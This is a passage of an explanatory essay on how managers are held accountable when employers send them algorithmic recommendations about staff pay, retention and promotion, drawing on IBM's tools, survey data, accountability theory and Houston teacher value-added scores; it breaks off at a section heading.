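# Accountability when managers are told to follow algorithmic advice about their staff

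## What are algorithmic talent recommendations, and what does accountability for them require?

A talent recommendation is software output that advises a manager on a person's hiring, pay, promotion, retention or dismissal. Employers buy or build the software, run it on their personnel records and send the results to managers. Some managers also get similar advice by asking a general chatbot themselves. Formally, the manager nearly always makes the decision, so she has to answer for it. She may have to explain why she followed advice she could not check, or why she rejected advice her superiors trusted.

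In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the manager of a nine-person claims team at an insurance company opens the annual pay review. She sees the label "high flight risk" beside one analyst's name, meaning a high predicted probability that he will soon resign, and a proposal to raise his salary by 10%. The two factors listed for the label are that his pay is below the market median and that he has spent 26 months in the same grade. She can click one button to accept the proposal or another to decline it. IBM has given its managers roughly this kind of pay advice.

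She also knows things that no company database holds. The analyst has told her that his wife is taking a job abroad and that he will leave in the summer whatever the company pays him. The woman at the next desk earns less than he does, trains every new starter, and has no label beside her name. Konjen (2025) explains in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that evaluations leave out mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions because they are hard to measure, and that software often lacks the context to interpret the data it does have. But the software may draw on thousands of careers, while she has watched perhaps thirty, and she may like some of her staff more than their work warrants.

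She can accept the raise, decline it, offer 4%, ask for the money to go to the trainer, ask the human resources (HR) department about the label, or let the deadline pass. Any recorded decision that departs from the recommendation, including an offer of 4%, is an override.

### The kinds of advice and the data behind them

A pay recommendation is a figure or a range, usually based on a person's salary, a benchmark for similar jobs elsewhere, recent performance ratings and the time since the last raise. For promotions, the software compares an employee's skills, grade history and training with those of people who were promoted before. For retention, a model estimates an employee's risk of leaving, or "flight risk", from patterns in the records of people who resigned, and the software then recommends a remedy such as a raise, a bonus or a new role.

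Performance recommendations propose a rating or pick out someone for a formal improvement plan. They can draw on much finer data than the other kinds. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists fifteen uses of software in managing people, including tracking work speed, location, fatigue and the tone of calls or emails, as well as rewarding good performance and sanctioning poor performance. Advice on dismissal and redundancy tends to come last. It ranks people by ratings, skills and cost, so any errors in the ratings carry over into the ranking.

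Those ratings deserve some suspicion because a performance score is usually an earlier manager's opinion expressed as a number. Software that learns from such scores presents old opinions to new managers as if they were measurements. In Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds*, Lynda Gratton, a professor of management practice at London Business School, warned that even with accurate data AI "replicates any bias already in the system".

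Language models have widened the range of inputs to talent recommendations. Lagonsin (2026), in *HiBob launches Galileo-powered workforce intelligence*, reported that the HR software company HiBob now combines a customer's workforce data with an outside library of HR guidance, and that the first AI agents cover job architecture (how a company defines its roles and grades), compensation and performance management. Advice from a product like this can mix a fact about the employee with a general view about good practice, and a manager who disagrees may find it hard to tell which one she is disputing.

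### A prediction is not yet a recommendation

"He will probably resign" and "pay him 10% more" are different claims, and the second needs a good deal more support than the first. Write *p₀* for the probability that the analyst resigns within a year if nothing changes, *p₁* for the probability if he gets the raise, *L* for what his departure would cost the company and *C* for the cost of the raise over that year. Looking at money alone, the raise is worth paying when

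(*p₀* − *p₁*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose he earns $80,000, so the raise costs $8,000, and replacing him would cost $40,000. His flight risk is 40%. If the raise would reduce it to 10%, the company would save an expected $12,000, which is more than the raise costs. If the raise would reduce it only to 25%, the expected saving would be $6,000 and the company would lose money, even though his starting flight risk is the same.

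The flight-risk model supplies only *p₀*. Estimating *p₁* requires knowing how raises affect people who would otherwise leave. Past records are a poor guide to that because employers gave raises to people they valued, who may have had other reasons to stay. Somebody also has to choose *L*, and somebody has to decide that the remedy is money rather than, say, a different supervisor.

In the insurance company's case, the manager knows that the analyst will leave with or without the raise. *p₀* and *p₁* are both close to 1, so the raise would make almost no difference, and the recommendation is wrong even though the prediction is right. Anyone who later asks the manager to justify an override needs to know whether she rejected the prediction or the recommendation, and they can't tell from a record that holds only "declined".

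### How hard the advice presses

The same 10% can reach a manager with very different force behind it. The table puts the possibilities in order.

| Degree of pressure | What reaches the manager | What it takes to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The flight risk alone | Nothing, since no one has proposed an action |
| Advice | The flight risk and a proposed 10% raise | Choosing something else |
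| Pre-filled default | A pay form with 10% already in the box | Noticing the figure and changing it |
| Comply or explain | The proposal, and a rule that she may depart from it only by giving a reason | Writing a reason that someone may read |
| Adherence target | The proposal, and a share of all proposals that she should carry out | Spending part of a limited allowance |
| Mandate | An instruction to pay 10% | Disobeying, or winning an exception from someone senior |

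A manager who gets only information decides for herself whether the risk matters, what to do about it and for whom. Advice gives her an option, but she still has to weigh it. When the system fills in a raise by default, the raise goes through if she does nothing. She then makes a decision only if she stops to look, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely.

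Under a comply-or-explain rule, a manager can reject a recommendation but must give reasons. This makes disagreeing more work, since she can accept with a click but has to write a paragraph, and perhaps have a conversation, to refuse. The employer can learn from the reasons managers give. But if it asks for them only when managers refuse, it won't find out whether managers had reasons for agreeing.

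The adherence rate is the share of recommendations received that a manager carries out. A target for this rate limits how many recommendations she can decline but lets her choose which ones. If the target is 90% and she receives twenty recommendations, she must carry out at least eighteen. Once she has declined two, she cannot decline the one about the departing analyst without missing the target, however good her evidence is. Under a mandate, she cannot decide on the raise at all, though she may still choose how to tell the analyst and whether to protest.

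Company policy does not always show which row applies. Two firms can run identical software, but if the director at one of them reads out the names of managers who declined its recommendations, the word "advice" in the policy is no longer accurate for those managers.

### What it means to hold the manager to account

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens proposed this narrow definition because people used the word so loosely that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wrote with the institutions of the European Union in mind, but he counts an individual as a possible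 actor and a superior as a possible forum, so the definition also fits an office fairly well.

At the insurance company, the manager is the actor, and her director, HR or a court can be the forum. Staff can also start the process. HRreview's *Pay decisions under strain as managers admit fairness doubts*, an article on a survey of 4,700 people managers, warns that managers without a reliable view of pay and performance data will keep facing appeals and complaints. These forums want different things, which Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes". A finance director may care about the cost of replacing the analyst, and HR about consistency between teams, while the woman at the next desk wants to know why he got the money.

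Bovens's definition excludes some things that companies call accountability. A dashboard that displays each manager's overrides provides transparency, but it becomes part of an accountability relation only when someone uses it to question a manager and listens to her answer. Bovens classes orders and financial incentives as control, because they direct conduct without any procedure in which people explain themselves. A bonus for following the software is therefore control, and involves no accountability until someone hears the manager's reasons.

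Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some would limit it to reporting, justifying and debating. Bovens includes them because, he argues, the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The possibility is enough, and the consequence may be informal or even favourable. This seems right for managers, since a manager whose director can read her explanation but can do nothing in response, good or bad, is only supplying information.

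Responsibility differs from accountability. The person responsible for a decision is the one to whom the decision and its effects can fairly be attributed. English speakers often use the two words interchangeably, but Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch separates *verantwoordelijkheid* (responsibility) from *verantwoording* (the giving of an account), though both come from the verb for "to answer". Legal liability, a third concept, is the law's power to make someone pay or suffer a penalty. An employer can be liable even if its directors never heard of the decision.

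The three do not always occur together. If the manager declines the raise and the analyst leaves in the summer, the manager's director may demand an explanation, and the manager is accountable for the refusal. She is hardly responsible for the departure, which would have happened anyway. Another manager who accepts twenty recommendations without opening them is responsible for what follows, but he is accountable to no one if nobody ever asks him about it.

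An inquiry can establish who was responsible, so the forum should not assume the answer in advance. The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, describes accountability as partly a matter of "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A software vendor, the HR staff who picked 10% as the remedy, and whoever set the budget all had a part in the analyst's raise. Bovens thinks that judging each person by their actual contribution, not their formal position, is morally far more adequate than letting the top official or any convenient member take the blame for everyone.

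It is fair to demand that a manager justify her decision only if she had enough knowledge, control and authority when she made it. She needed to know what the recommendation was based on, how often such recommendations are wrong, and enough about the employee to compare against it. Her choice had to affect the result, and she needed time to make it properly. She also needed the authority to decide otherwise, in practice as well as in the policy document. If a company shows her only a score, it can reasonably ask whether she looked for contrary evidence, but it cannot ask her to defend the score. If the company requires her to follow the recommendation, it can ask how she carried out the instruction, but whoever issued the instruction should explain why the analyst got 10%.

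### How common such advice is

The most quoted figures come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*. Resume Builder, a website that sells help with job applications, commissioned the online polling platform Pollfish to survey 1,342 full-time American managers in June 2025. All had direct reports, a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people under them. Of the managers who used it for such decisions, 78% said they used it to determine raises, 77% promotions, 66% layoffs and 64% terminations. Roughly 48% of all managers surveyed therefore said they used AI to determine raises, and 39% terminations.

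The word "determine" may overstate AI's role, since, as Axios noted, the data don't show whether a manager had AI organise material for a review or asked ChatGPT whom to lay off next. Of the managers who used AI on their teams, 5% let it decide without human input all the time and 16% did so often. Yet nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed, which is hard to reconcile with giving no input.

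ChatGPT was the main tool for 53% of the managers who used AI, followed by Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Much of this advice therefore probably came from chatbots that managers had chosen to consult, rather than from systems their employers had set up to advise them. In Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025), employment lawyers suggested that the practice may be more extensive than employers realise. Employers cannot ask anyone to account for following advice if they do not know it was given.

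*Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (The Global Recruiter, 12 November 2026) reports HiBob's figures from HR professionals. These support a weaker claim, that AI is "informing" performance ratings (64%), promotions (51%), pay rises (50%) and redundancies (42%). Among respondents who use AI to review decisions about people, 57% said it had prompted them to reconsider someone initially passed over for promotion. HiBob sells AI for pay and performance decisions, so it has a commercial interest in publicising results like that one.

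Sources with less at stake report patchier adoption. SHRM, the American professional association for HR, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, and 39% said their HR function used AI. Adoption was highest in recruiting, at 27%, and talent management was among the areas where it was lowest. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), an OECD study based on telephone interviews with 6,047 mid-level managers, put the adoption of algorithmic management at 90% in the United States, 79% on average in the European countries surveyed and 40% in Japan. However, that measure includes tools for scheduling work and allocating tasks, and the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* adds that evaluation tools are highly prevalent only in the United States. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* cites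 an autumn 2026 survey of 1,000 managers in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier.

The evidence suggests that AI advice about staff is common, that managers often seek it out themselves, and that formal recommendations on pay or dismissal are much rarer than the headlines imply. Where such recommendations exist, managers are uneasy about who is accountable for them. Unclear accountability was the most frequent worry in the interviews that Milanez and colleagues analysed, at 28%. In HiBob's survey, 73% of HR respondents said they had used information from AI to challenge a decision that a manager proposed, which suggests one way managers may be called to account. In those cases, HR already had the software's output when it questioned the manager.

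## How firmly do companies tell managers to act, and how do they see who does not?

Most of the public information on this comes from IBM, which has advised its managers on raises and resignations since 2012 and sells similar software to other employers. IBM executives have described the advice, said roughly how many managers disagreed with it, and claimed that managers who declined it lost far more of their staff. They have said much less about what happened to those managers.

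### What IBM sends its managers

The first tool, Proactive Retention, used a model with 11 factors to predict who would resign. Sheopuri (2018), in *Case Study of IBM's Use of Cognitive People Analytics*, writes that the tool compared the person's likelihood of leaving and the size of a possible raise with what the departure would cost IBM, and then proposed a salary increase. This is nearly the same calculation as the one for the analyst at the insurance company, but he does not explain how IBM estimated the effect of a raise on the chance of leaving. Sheopuri, who managed people analytics at IBM, puts the net benefit since 2012 at more than $250 million.

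According to the NZ Herald, Diane Gherson, then IBM's chief human resources officer, told a reporter in 2019 that the company's retention programme left out low performers and concentrated on people whose skills were in high demand. The model used thousands of factors, including job tenure, recent promotions and how a person's pay compared with that of others inside and outside the company. In one case it flagged a software engineer whose manager did not know that she was comparing herself with three women from her university course, all of whom IBM had promoted faster. After the alert she got more mentoring and harder assignments, and she stayed. A manager could hardly have found that pattern, because the three women worked in other parts of the company.

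Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, said the company could predict with 95% accuracy who was likely to leave within six months. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 employees leave in six months, and a model flags 50 people, of whom 25 leave. With 25 false alarms and 25 missed leavers, the model has classified 950 people correctly, so it is 95% accurate even though half of its alerts are wrong. A model that predicted nobody would leave would also be 95% accurate. A manager deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know what share of flagged people leave, which the 95% figure may not measure.

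The retention warnings later became part of a wider set of alerts. *The business case for AI in HR*, which IBM's own research institute compiled from interviews with 20 of the company's senior HR executives, describes alerts to first-line managers about individual team members. These identify people who have been on the team a long time, have certain skills and are ready for promotion, people who may leave, and salespeople who may miss a quota. According to the report, the alerts help managers act consistently with company policy by "recommending decisions that HR would like to see implemented".

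Pay advice comes from a separate tool. SHRM called it CogniPay in May 2019, and Business Insider described what seems to be the same product as "Compensation Advisor with Watson" (Watson is IBM's brand for its AI services). The tool combines dozens of data points, including performance, the market rate for a person's skills, IBM's forecast of its need for those skills, and the cost of replacing the person. It then proposes a high raise, an average one or none. Mercer's *Building the business case* recounts that IBM started with a pilot after someone in the compensation department saw that managers needed help using data to make these decisions. By the time of the report on AI in HR, IBM was extending the tool to tens of thousands of first-line managers.

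### Advice with HR's wishes attached

IBM's executives have consistently said that managers may refuse the system's pay advice. In *The business case for AI in HR*, the company says that managers can override the advice for any employee and that it encourages them to feel comfortable doing so. In Fisher's 2019 *Fortune* article, *An Algorithm May Decide Your Next Pay Raise*, Gherson said that managers know their staff better than the algorithms do and "still have the last word". Marc Wangel, who led a team of 12 in IBM's federal government practice, told Fisher that he saw the system as a source of insights, not orders. He liked it mainly because it saved him from searching through several sets of HR records.

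The advice still puts some pressure on a manager, even without a threat. A manager who gets an alert learns what the model predicts and what HR wants her to do about it, and she will need HR's support the next time she hires someone or has a dispute with one of her staff. Among the degrees of pressure set out earlier, this counts as advice, but it comes from a department with an interest in what she does.

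In more recent accounts, the manager keeps her formal authority. *IBM’s HR team saved 12,000 hours in 18 months* (Williams, 2023) reports that software now identifies which employees qualify for a raise or promotion and sends the results to managers to cross-check. A manager can ask why someone is missing from the list, and the tool may show that the employee lacks a certification and give the dates of the next exams. This helps a manager who had overlooked the requirement, but is less useful if she thinks the requirement is silly, since the tool presumably cannot waive it.

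Nickle LaMoreaux, who succeeded Gherson as IBM's HR chief, writes in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* that IBM recommends raises based on skills, market scarcity and years in the role, but that how much to give is "always the manager's final decision". She told HR Brew (2026) that the premium IBM places on developing skills affects base pay. So an IBM manager who wants to give a large raise to someone with a skill in low demand is departing from a deliberate pay policy as well as doubting a prediction. An override record that doesn't distinguish between these two disagreements will be hard to learn from.

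Guillaud (2026) gives a less comfortable account from France in *L'IA arrive pour les salaires et ça ne va pas vous plaire*. Drawing on an earlier report in the magazine *Capital*, he writes that employees and unions attacked Compensation Advisor as the real arbiter of raises. Managers and HR staff often follow it, he says, because anyone who contests a recommendation has to justify doing so. That would make it a comply-or-explain system. Guillaud's account is second-hand, and he does not say what form the justification takes or who reads it. But it is consistent with LaMoreaux's, since a manager can make the final decision and still have to explain any departure from the advice.

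There is no public evidence that IBM has punished a manager for refusing a talent recommendation. Neither its executives' accounts nor Guillaud, who is hostile to the tool, mentions adherence targets, warnings or marks against managers in their own appraisals. IBM has used compulsion elsewhere in HR, however. LaMoreaux writes that in 2018 it shut down the telephone line and email address through which 350,000 employees reached HR, and withdrew HR partners (staff who advise a part of the business) from first-line managers worldwide, to force people to use a chatbot called AskHR. HR's net promoter score, a measure of satisfaction that runs from −100 to +100, fell from +19 to −35 and has since risen to +74. The change forced managers to use the chatbot, not to follow talent recommendations, but it also removed the most obvious person for them to consult when they doubted one.

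### "Twice as high"

IBM's best-known argument for following the advice comes from Gherson, who told Fisher that "at one point" the data showed that a 10% raise for a certain group of employees would reduce their flight risk by 90%. She said that managers who did not take that advice had twice as much attrition (the share of a team that leaves) as managers who did.

To make such a comparison, IBM had to know which managers received the advice, what each of them did about it, and who later left their teams. It must therefore have kept a record of compliance, at least long enough to do the analysis. It would also have needed a record to produce the figure that Joanna Daly, then its vice president of compensation, gave SHRM in December 2019, when she said that "less than 5 percent of managers" had disagreed with the pay recommendations. The company therefore had the information to list these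 managers by name, but neither statement shows that a director ever saw such a list, and an analyst could have used anonymous codes.

Daly counted managers, so her figure is not an override rate, which is the share of recommendations that managers decline. If 1,000 managers receive ten recommendations each and 40 of them decline one apiece, 4% of managers have disagreed but the override rate is 0.4%. If those 40 decline all ten, the override rate is 4%. Daly may also have counted only managers who disagreed often, or only those who filed an objection, and in either case her figure would describe a very different workforce.

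The attrition claim exists in three versions. In Gherson's, teams whose managers declined to follow the recommendations lost twice as many people as teams whose managers followed them. Daly's is that managers who follow the recommendations have cut their attrition by 50%. IBM's estimate, given to SHRM in May 2019, is that attrition has fallen by 50% as a result of managers acting on CogniPay's advice. These may all be one finding, because if one group's attrition is double another's, the second group's is half the first's. But they do not mean the same thing. Only Gherson's version, which compares two groups of managers, follows from a simple count. Daly's implies that the followers' teams used to lose more people than they do now, and IBM's also attributes the fall to managers acting on the advice.

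Gherson's remark doesn't make clear how IBM got the 90% figure. IBM may have followed employees who received raises, or it may have rerun the model with higher salaries. Pay is one of the model's inputs, so a raise may lower a person's flight-risk score whether or not he has changed his mind about leaving. If IBM only reran the model, the figure measures the change in scores rather than what employees did.

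A raise could remove nine-tenths of an employee's risk of leaving and still only halve the team's attrition, because team attrition includes people the advice didn't cover. Suppose that in a team of ten, two people have a 40% chance of leaving and the other eight have a 9% chance. If the manager declines the raises recommended for the two, she can expect to lose about 1.5 people. If she grants them and each of the two risks falls to 4%, she can expect to lose 0.8, about half as many. So Gherson's two figures could both be true, and IBM's raises could be as effective as she believed.

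The comparison cannot show that they were, though, because managers who declined the advice probably differed from those who followed it in ways that also affect how many people leave. The table describes an invented company in which raises have no effect on resignations.

| Situation of the team | Advice followed: employees who left | Advice declined: employees who left |
|---|---|---|
| Ample pay budget, secure office | 54 of 900 (6%) | 18 of 300 (6%) |
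| Tight pay budget, office under threat of closure | 18 of 100 (18%) | 126 of 700 (18%) |
| All teams | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) | 144 of 1,000 (14.4%) |

Within each kind of team, attrition is the same whether or not the manager followed the advice. People leave threatened offices three times as often as secure ones, whatever happens to their pay. Most managers in threatened offices declined the advice because they had no money for raises, so their teams make up most of the right-hand column and raise its overall attrition. An executive who saw only the bottom row could truthfully say that managers who declined the advice had exactly twice the attrition of those who followed it.

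Budgets are only one way for this to happen. A manager with a weak or unhappy team may be too busy with urgent problems to open her alerts. A manager who knows that someone is leaving anyway, like the one at the insurance company, will sensibly decline to pay him to stay, and his departure will then count against her. Gherson herself suggested to Fisher that a manager might decline because she has good reasons to want the employee gone. The resignation she hoped for then raises the attrition of the group that ignored the advice. IBM's exclusion of low performers should make such cases rarer, but a manager may still want to lose a good performer who is a bad colleague.

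If Daly's figure applies to the same managers, the problem gets worse, because managers who do something that fewer than one in twenty of their peers do are likely to be unusual in other ways too. Differences between managers can also mislead in the other direction. If the managers who declined tended to be experienced ones whose teams were already loyal, a simple comparison would make raises look ineffective even if they helped.

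IBM could have measured the advice's effect on attrition by choosing at random which of two similar groups of managers received it, then comparing attrition across the whole of each group, including the managers who ignored the advice. The pilot gave it an opportunity to do this, since some countries got the pay tool before others. The company knows the principle, because *The business case for AI in HR* recommends control groups and before-and-after comparisons, and concedes that no one can prove beyond all doubt that a return came from the software. The same report calls the early trials of the pay tool successful but gives no results from them.

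IBM told SHRM in May 2019 that CogniPay and two career tools had saved more than $100 million in the previous year. That sum included the value of workers who would probably have left otherwise, but comparing willing and unwilling managers cannot establish how many would have left. Brian Kropp of the advisory firm Gartner, which counted IBM among its clients, said in the NZ Herald's article that it was still somewhat unknown whether such systems predict departures well and whether the suggested remedies work. He thought they were better than a manager guessing, which is plausible but a much more modest claim than halving attrition.

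### Companies that keep the software away from the verdict

Some employers don't give managers algorithmic recommendations about their staff, so there is no advice to follow and there are no overrides to count. JPMorgan Chase, the American bank, lets employees use its in-house chatbot to help write performance reviews, but bars them from using it to set a score or decide a promotion. The chatbot can still influence the score. If it turns a manager's notes into a paragraph that calls someone "inconsistent", she will probably have that word in mind when she picks the score.

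Prasad Setty, who led Google's people analytics group, has said that his team designed a model to predict the decisions of the committees that promote engineers, hoping to save the committees time. The model performed well in tests, but the engineers on the committees rejected it because they wanted to make the decisions themselves and did not want to hide behind a black box. Google gave up the model, and Setty's team concluded that people should make decisions about staff, with data to inform them.

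Google's engineers were hardly afraid of algorithms, and the model was apparently rather good, but they objected as a group before the company had deployed anything, and their objection settled the matter for everyone. An IBM manager, by contrast, can object only after the advice has arrived, one employee at a time, and possibly with a reason. When a group refuses a model before it is deployed, there is no override rate to record, and no single manager stands out for refusing.

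There is also a case against leaving pay entirely to managers. Guillaud reports that Syndio, which sells pay-analysis software, examined more than 150,000 pay structures and found that employer, job level and performance rating left nearly 30% of the differences in pay unexplained. Syndio profits from that finding, and some of the unexplained difference may reflect real merits that its data missed. But some of it surely reflects managers who pay more to people who ask or people they like. An employer that wants to fix this needs to know when its managers depart from the standard figure.

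### How a refusal becomes a number

Tracking starts when the software sends a recommendation and opens a log entry for it. The invented entry below tracks the insurance manager's decision to offer her analyst 4% when the system proposed 10%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Raise of 10%, sent 2 March, answer due 16 March |
| Prediction | Flight risk 40%, model version 7 |
| Grounds shown to the manager | Pay below market median; 26 months in grade |
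| First opened | 9 March |
| Response | 11 March: raise of 4% |
| Classification | Override |
| Reason code | "Information not in the system" |
| Comment | "Leaving this summer for family reasons" |
| Outcome | Resigned 30 June |

Each line records something that someone may ask about later. The model version matters because the company may since have corrected the fault she spotted. The grounds shown to her matter because it would be unfair to judge her against facts she never saw. IBM's report goes further than this entry and recommends telling managers what a recommendation aims to achieve, what data went into it, which variables influenced it most and how accurate it is likely to be. A company that follows this advice and stores what it displayed can later reconstruct the decision as the manager faced it.

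The comment line can pressure managers to break confidences. The analyst told his manager about his wife's job in confidence. To defend her override, she has to enter some of what he said in a company database, where HR will see it and it may be used to train a later model. If she keeps the confidence and writes only "disagree", her refusal looks careless.

The insurer can then calculate a few simple measures from the log. Suppose another of its managers receives 40 recommendations in a year, follows 26, overrides 10 and leaves 4 unanswered.

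| What she did | Number | Share of the 40 received | Share of the 36 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 26 | 65% | 72% |
| Overrode | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Left unanswered | 4 | 10% | Not counted |

Her adherence rate is 65% and her override rate is 25%. The remaining 10% is the four recommendations she did not answer. If a dashboard counted only the 36 she answered, the rates would be 72% and 28%, and she could have raised her adherence rate to 100% (26 out of 26) by ignoring the ten recommendations she disagreed with instead of overriding them. Dividing by all 40 recommendations prevents this, although ignoring a recommendation then lowers her adherence rate as much as overriding it.

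The next measure is time to act, which can be counted from when a recommendation arrives or from when the manager first opens it. The insurance analyst's manager answered the recommendation about him nine days after it arrived and two days after first opening it. Time from arrival shows whether advice on an urgent retention risk is lying unread. Time from opening gives a rough idea of whether the manager thought about the advice, and very short times matter as much as long ones. If the manager with 40 recommendations accepted 20 of her 26 within ten seconds of opening them, she was probably rubber-stamping, which her adherence rate will not show. A quick answer isn't proof of this, because she may have made up her mind about a familiar employee weeks before.

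Reason codes sort the overrides by cause. Suppose that of her ten overrides, four carry the code "no budget left", three "employee has already resigned or moved", one "different amount" and two "disagree with assessment". In seven of the ten cases, then, she didn't dispute the software's assessment of the employee. She disagreed outright with only two of the 40 recommendations, or 5%. An executive who concluded from her 25% override rate that she distrusted the software would be mostly wrong. The sensible remedy would be to check the budget and update the staff list before sending out advice. Reason codes are useful here only if the menu includes the true reason. When it doesn't, managers pick the closest code or the first one.

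The company can then compare her with her peers. If managers across the insurer override 12% of recommendations on average, she would be expected to override about five out of 40. She overrode ten, so she looks like an outlier. But even if every manager had the same 12% chance of overriding each recommendation, about 1.8% of them would reach ten or more by luck. The dashboard would therefore flag three or four out of 200 such managers by chance. Her recommendations may also have been worse than other managers', for instance because the salary benchmark for her region was out of date. A fair comparison would compare her with managers who received the same kind of advice about similar staff with similar budgets.

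A better use of peer comparison is to look at whom the overrides affect. If half of the 40 recommendations a manager received concerned women, but nine of her ten overrides did, somebody should ask her why. IBM says it analyses its managers' decisions in roughly this way, to show where they deviate from expectations and what statistically accounts for the disparities. This may be the most valuable use of an override record for an employee with a biased manager, and it is a strong argument for keeping one.

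### What happens after the dashboard

Follow-up can begin with a reminder, which the system sends the manager a few days before her unanswered recommendations expire. If she still does nothing, or if she overrides a recommendation that the company considers important, the case may be escalated to her director or to HR. Someone may then review her overrides with her, which companies call coaching. Finally, her response and override rates may appear in her own appraisal and so affect her pay.

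A reminder only requires a manager to respond, although if she is busy, the quickest response is to accept the advice. Escalation changes who monitors her response. The coaching conversation is the first stage at which someone has to hear her reasons, so it is the first that clearly counts as accountability in Bovens's sense. It can also help HR, because a manager may explain that the benchmark is out of date and needs fixing. Once her appraisal includes her adherence rate, the company has made following the advice a target. The company's ability to apply this pressure does not establish how managers will respond to it.

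IBM's public statements cover only part of this sequence. Its attrition comparison implies that it keeps a log, and its report describes analysing managers' decisions and a system that learns from them. Guillaud adds the duty to justify. None of these accounts of the pay tool mentions reminders, escalation or appraisal, and it would be wrong to assume that IBM uses them just because it could.

An employer has an innocent reason to keep the log, because the software can learn from managers' decisions. If managers in one city keep offering more than the software proposes for a certain skill, the software can improve its advice by raising its figure there. But IBM says that managers tend to follow the recommendations, so most of the decisions the system learns from will be its own proposals, approved by a manager. Unless the log separates considered agreement from a quick click, both will count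 as evidence that the proposal was right.

Vendors' products make such records easier to keep, but don't prove that anyone keeps them. Guillaud says Syndio's product analyses an employee's career and performance, compares them with those of colleagues, takes account of regional rules and outside pay data, and produces a figure. Once a company has a standard figure for each employee, it can calculate how far every manager departs from it by subtraction. Syndio's customers include Microsoft, Siemens and Walmart, but this doesn't show whether managers at those companies can reject the figure, or who hears about it if they do.

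### How little employers disclose

IBM is unusually open, but an outsider still cannot calculate its override rate because the company has not published how many recommendations it sends or how many its managers decline. It has not said what Daly counted as disagreement, how many people were in the group that Gherson described, or how long IBM followed their teams. It also has not published the share of flagged employees who went on to resign, which a manager would need to know before sensibly trusting an alert. Both of its figures on managers who declined date from 2019, and later accounts describe the tool's purpose and managers' freedom to decline but do not update either figure.

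Other companies disclose less. It is hard to find a private employer that has published an adherence target for talent recommendations, or a rule about what happens to managers who miss one. Such targets may be rare, but it is equally possible that companies keep them in internal guidance or that directors apply them only in conversation. The fullest record of pressure to agree with a score comes from public schools in Houston and Tennessee, where officials had to conduct more of their business openly.

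The silence fits poorly with what HR chiefs say they want. In a survey by IBM (2026), 71% of them said their workforce most needs the ability to oversee, check and overrule AI outputs, while only 29% of employees ranked judgment as important. An employer that holds this view has good reason to tell its managers how often their colleagues override recommendations, how often those overrides turn out well, and what follows when one doesn't. Without that information, a manager about to decline a recommendation has to guess how unusual the decision is and who will notice.

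## What happened when school principals were expected to agree with a score?

Public school principals in Houston and Tennessee had clearer instructions. Their employers put in writing how many low-scoring teachers should leave, or how far a principal's ratings could differ from a computed score. A lawsuit and a series of state reports made the details public. A principal is a manager who observes teachers' lessons, rates the teachers and has a large say in who stays. In the 2010s, many principals also received a value-added score for some of their teachers, which is a statistical estimate of a teacher's effect on students' test results.

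A teacher's score alone is not a recommendation, just as an estimate of an employee's risk of leaving is not a recommendation to offer a raise. Houston turned the score into something close to a talent recommendation by making a low score a reason to let a teacher go. Tennessee compared the score with the principal's own rating of the same teacher and sent coaches to schools where the two often differed widely.

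### From test results to a rating

Houston's school district licensed its scores from SAS, a private software company. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), describes the calculation in outline. The software works out how much a teacher's students have improved on standardised tests, takes the average, and compares it with the statewide average for students in the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate tends to wander by chance:

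index = (class's average growth − state's average growth) ÷ standard error

If a class improves by 3 points less than the state average and the standard error is 1.4, the teacher's index is about −2.1, which falls in the lowest of Houston's five ratings. A smaller class with the same shortfall might have a standard error of 2, because an estimate based on fewer students is less precise. Its teacher would have an index of −1.5 and receive the next rating up.

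The last column of the table below gives the share of exactly average teachers who would land in each band by chance, if the errors follow a bell curve and SAS has estimated them correctly. The figures in that column are not Houston's.

| Index | Houston's rating | Exactly average teachers who would land here |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | Above | 14% |
| −1 to 1 | No detectable difference | 68% |
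| −2 to −1 | Below | 14% |
| Under −2 | Well below | 2% |

So nearly a third of exactly average teachers would get some other label in a given year. The cutoffs between bands are also more precise than the measurement. Rothstein, the teachers' expert witness, pointed out that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 produce different ratings but do not differ meaningfully.

Besides luck, the students a teacher is assigned may also distort the score. Amrein-Beardsley and Collins (2012), in *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*, collected complaints about this from Houston teachers. One teacher described a principal who made a sixth-grade and an eighth-grade science teacher swap classes. The sixth-grade teacher, who had had the highest scores in the school, now showed no growth, while the other, whose scores had been low every year, began to collect the biggest bonuses. Teachers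 of gifted classes said that students already scoring near the top of a test had little room to improve, and in January 2012 both SAS and the district's head of human resources acknowledged by email that this hurt some of these teachers. SAS has maintained that students' backgrounds do not distort the scores, because the model uses each student's earlier results. A principal who knows the classrooms may have good reason to doubt that in a particular case, just as the insurance manager had good reason to doubt her analyst's raise.

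She could not have checked the arithmetic, though, because SAS treated its software as a trade secret. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to. It also told teachers that it would not recalculate one teacher's score after a mistake, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's results.

### Houston's goal for departures

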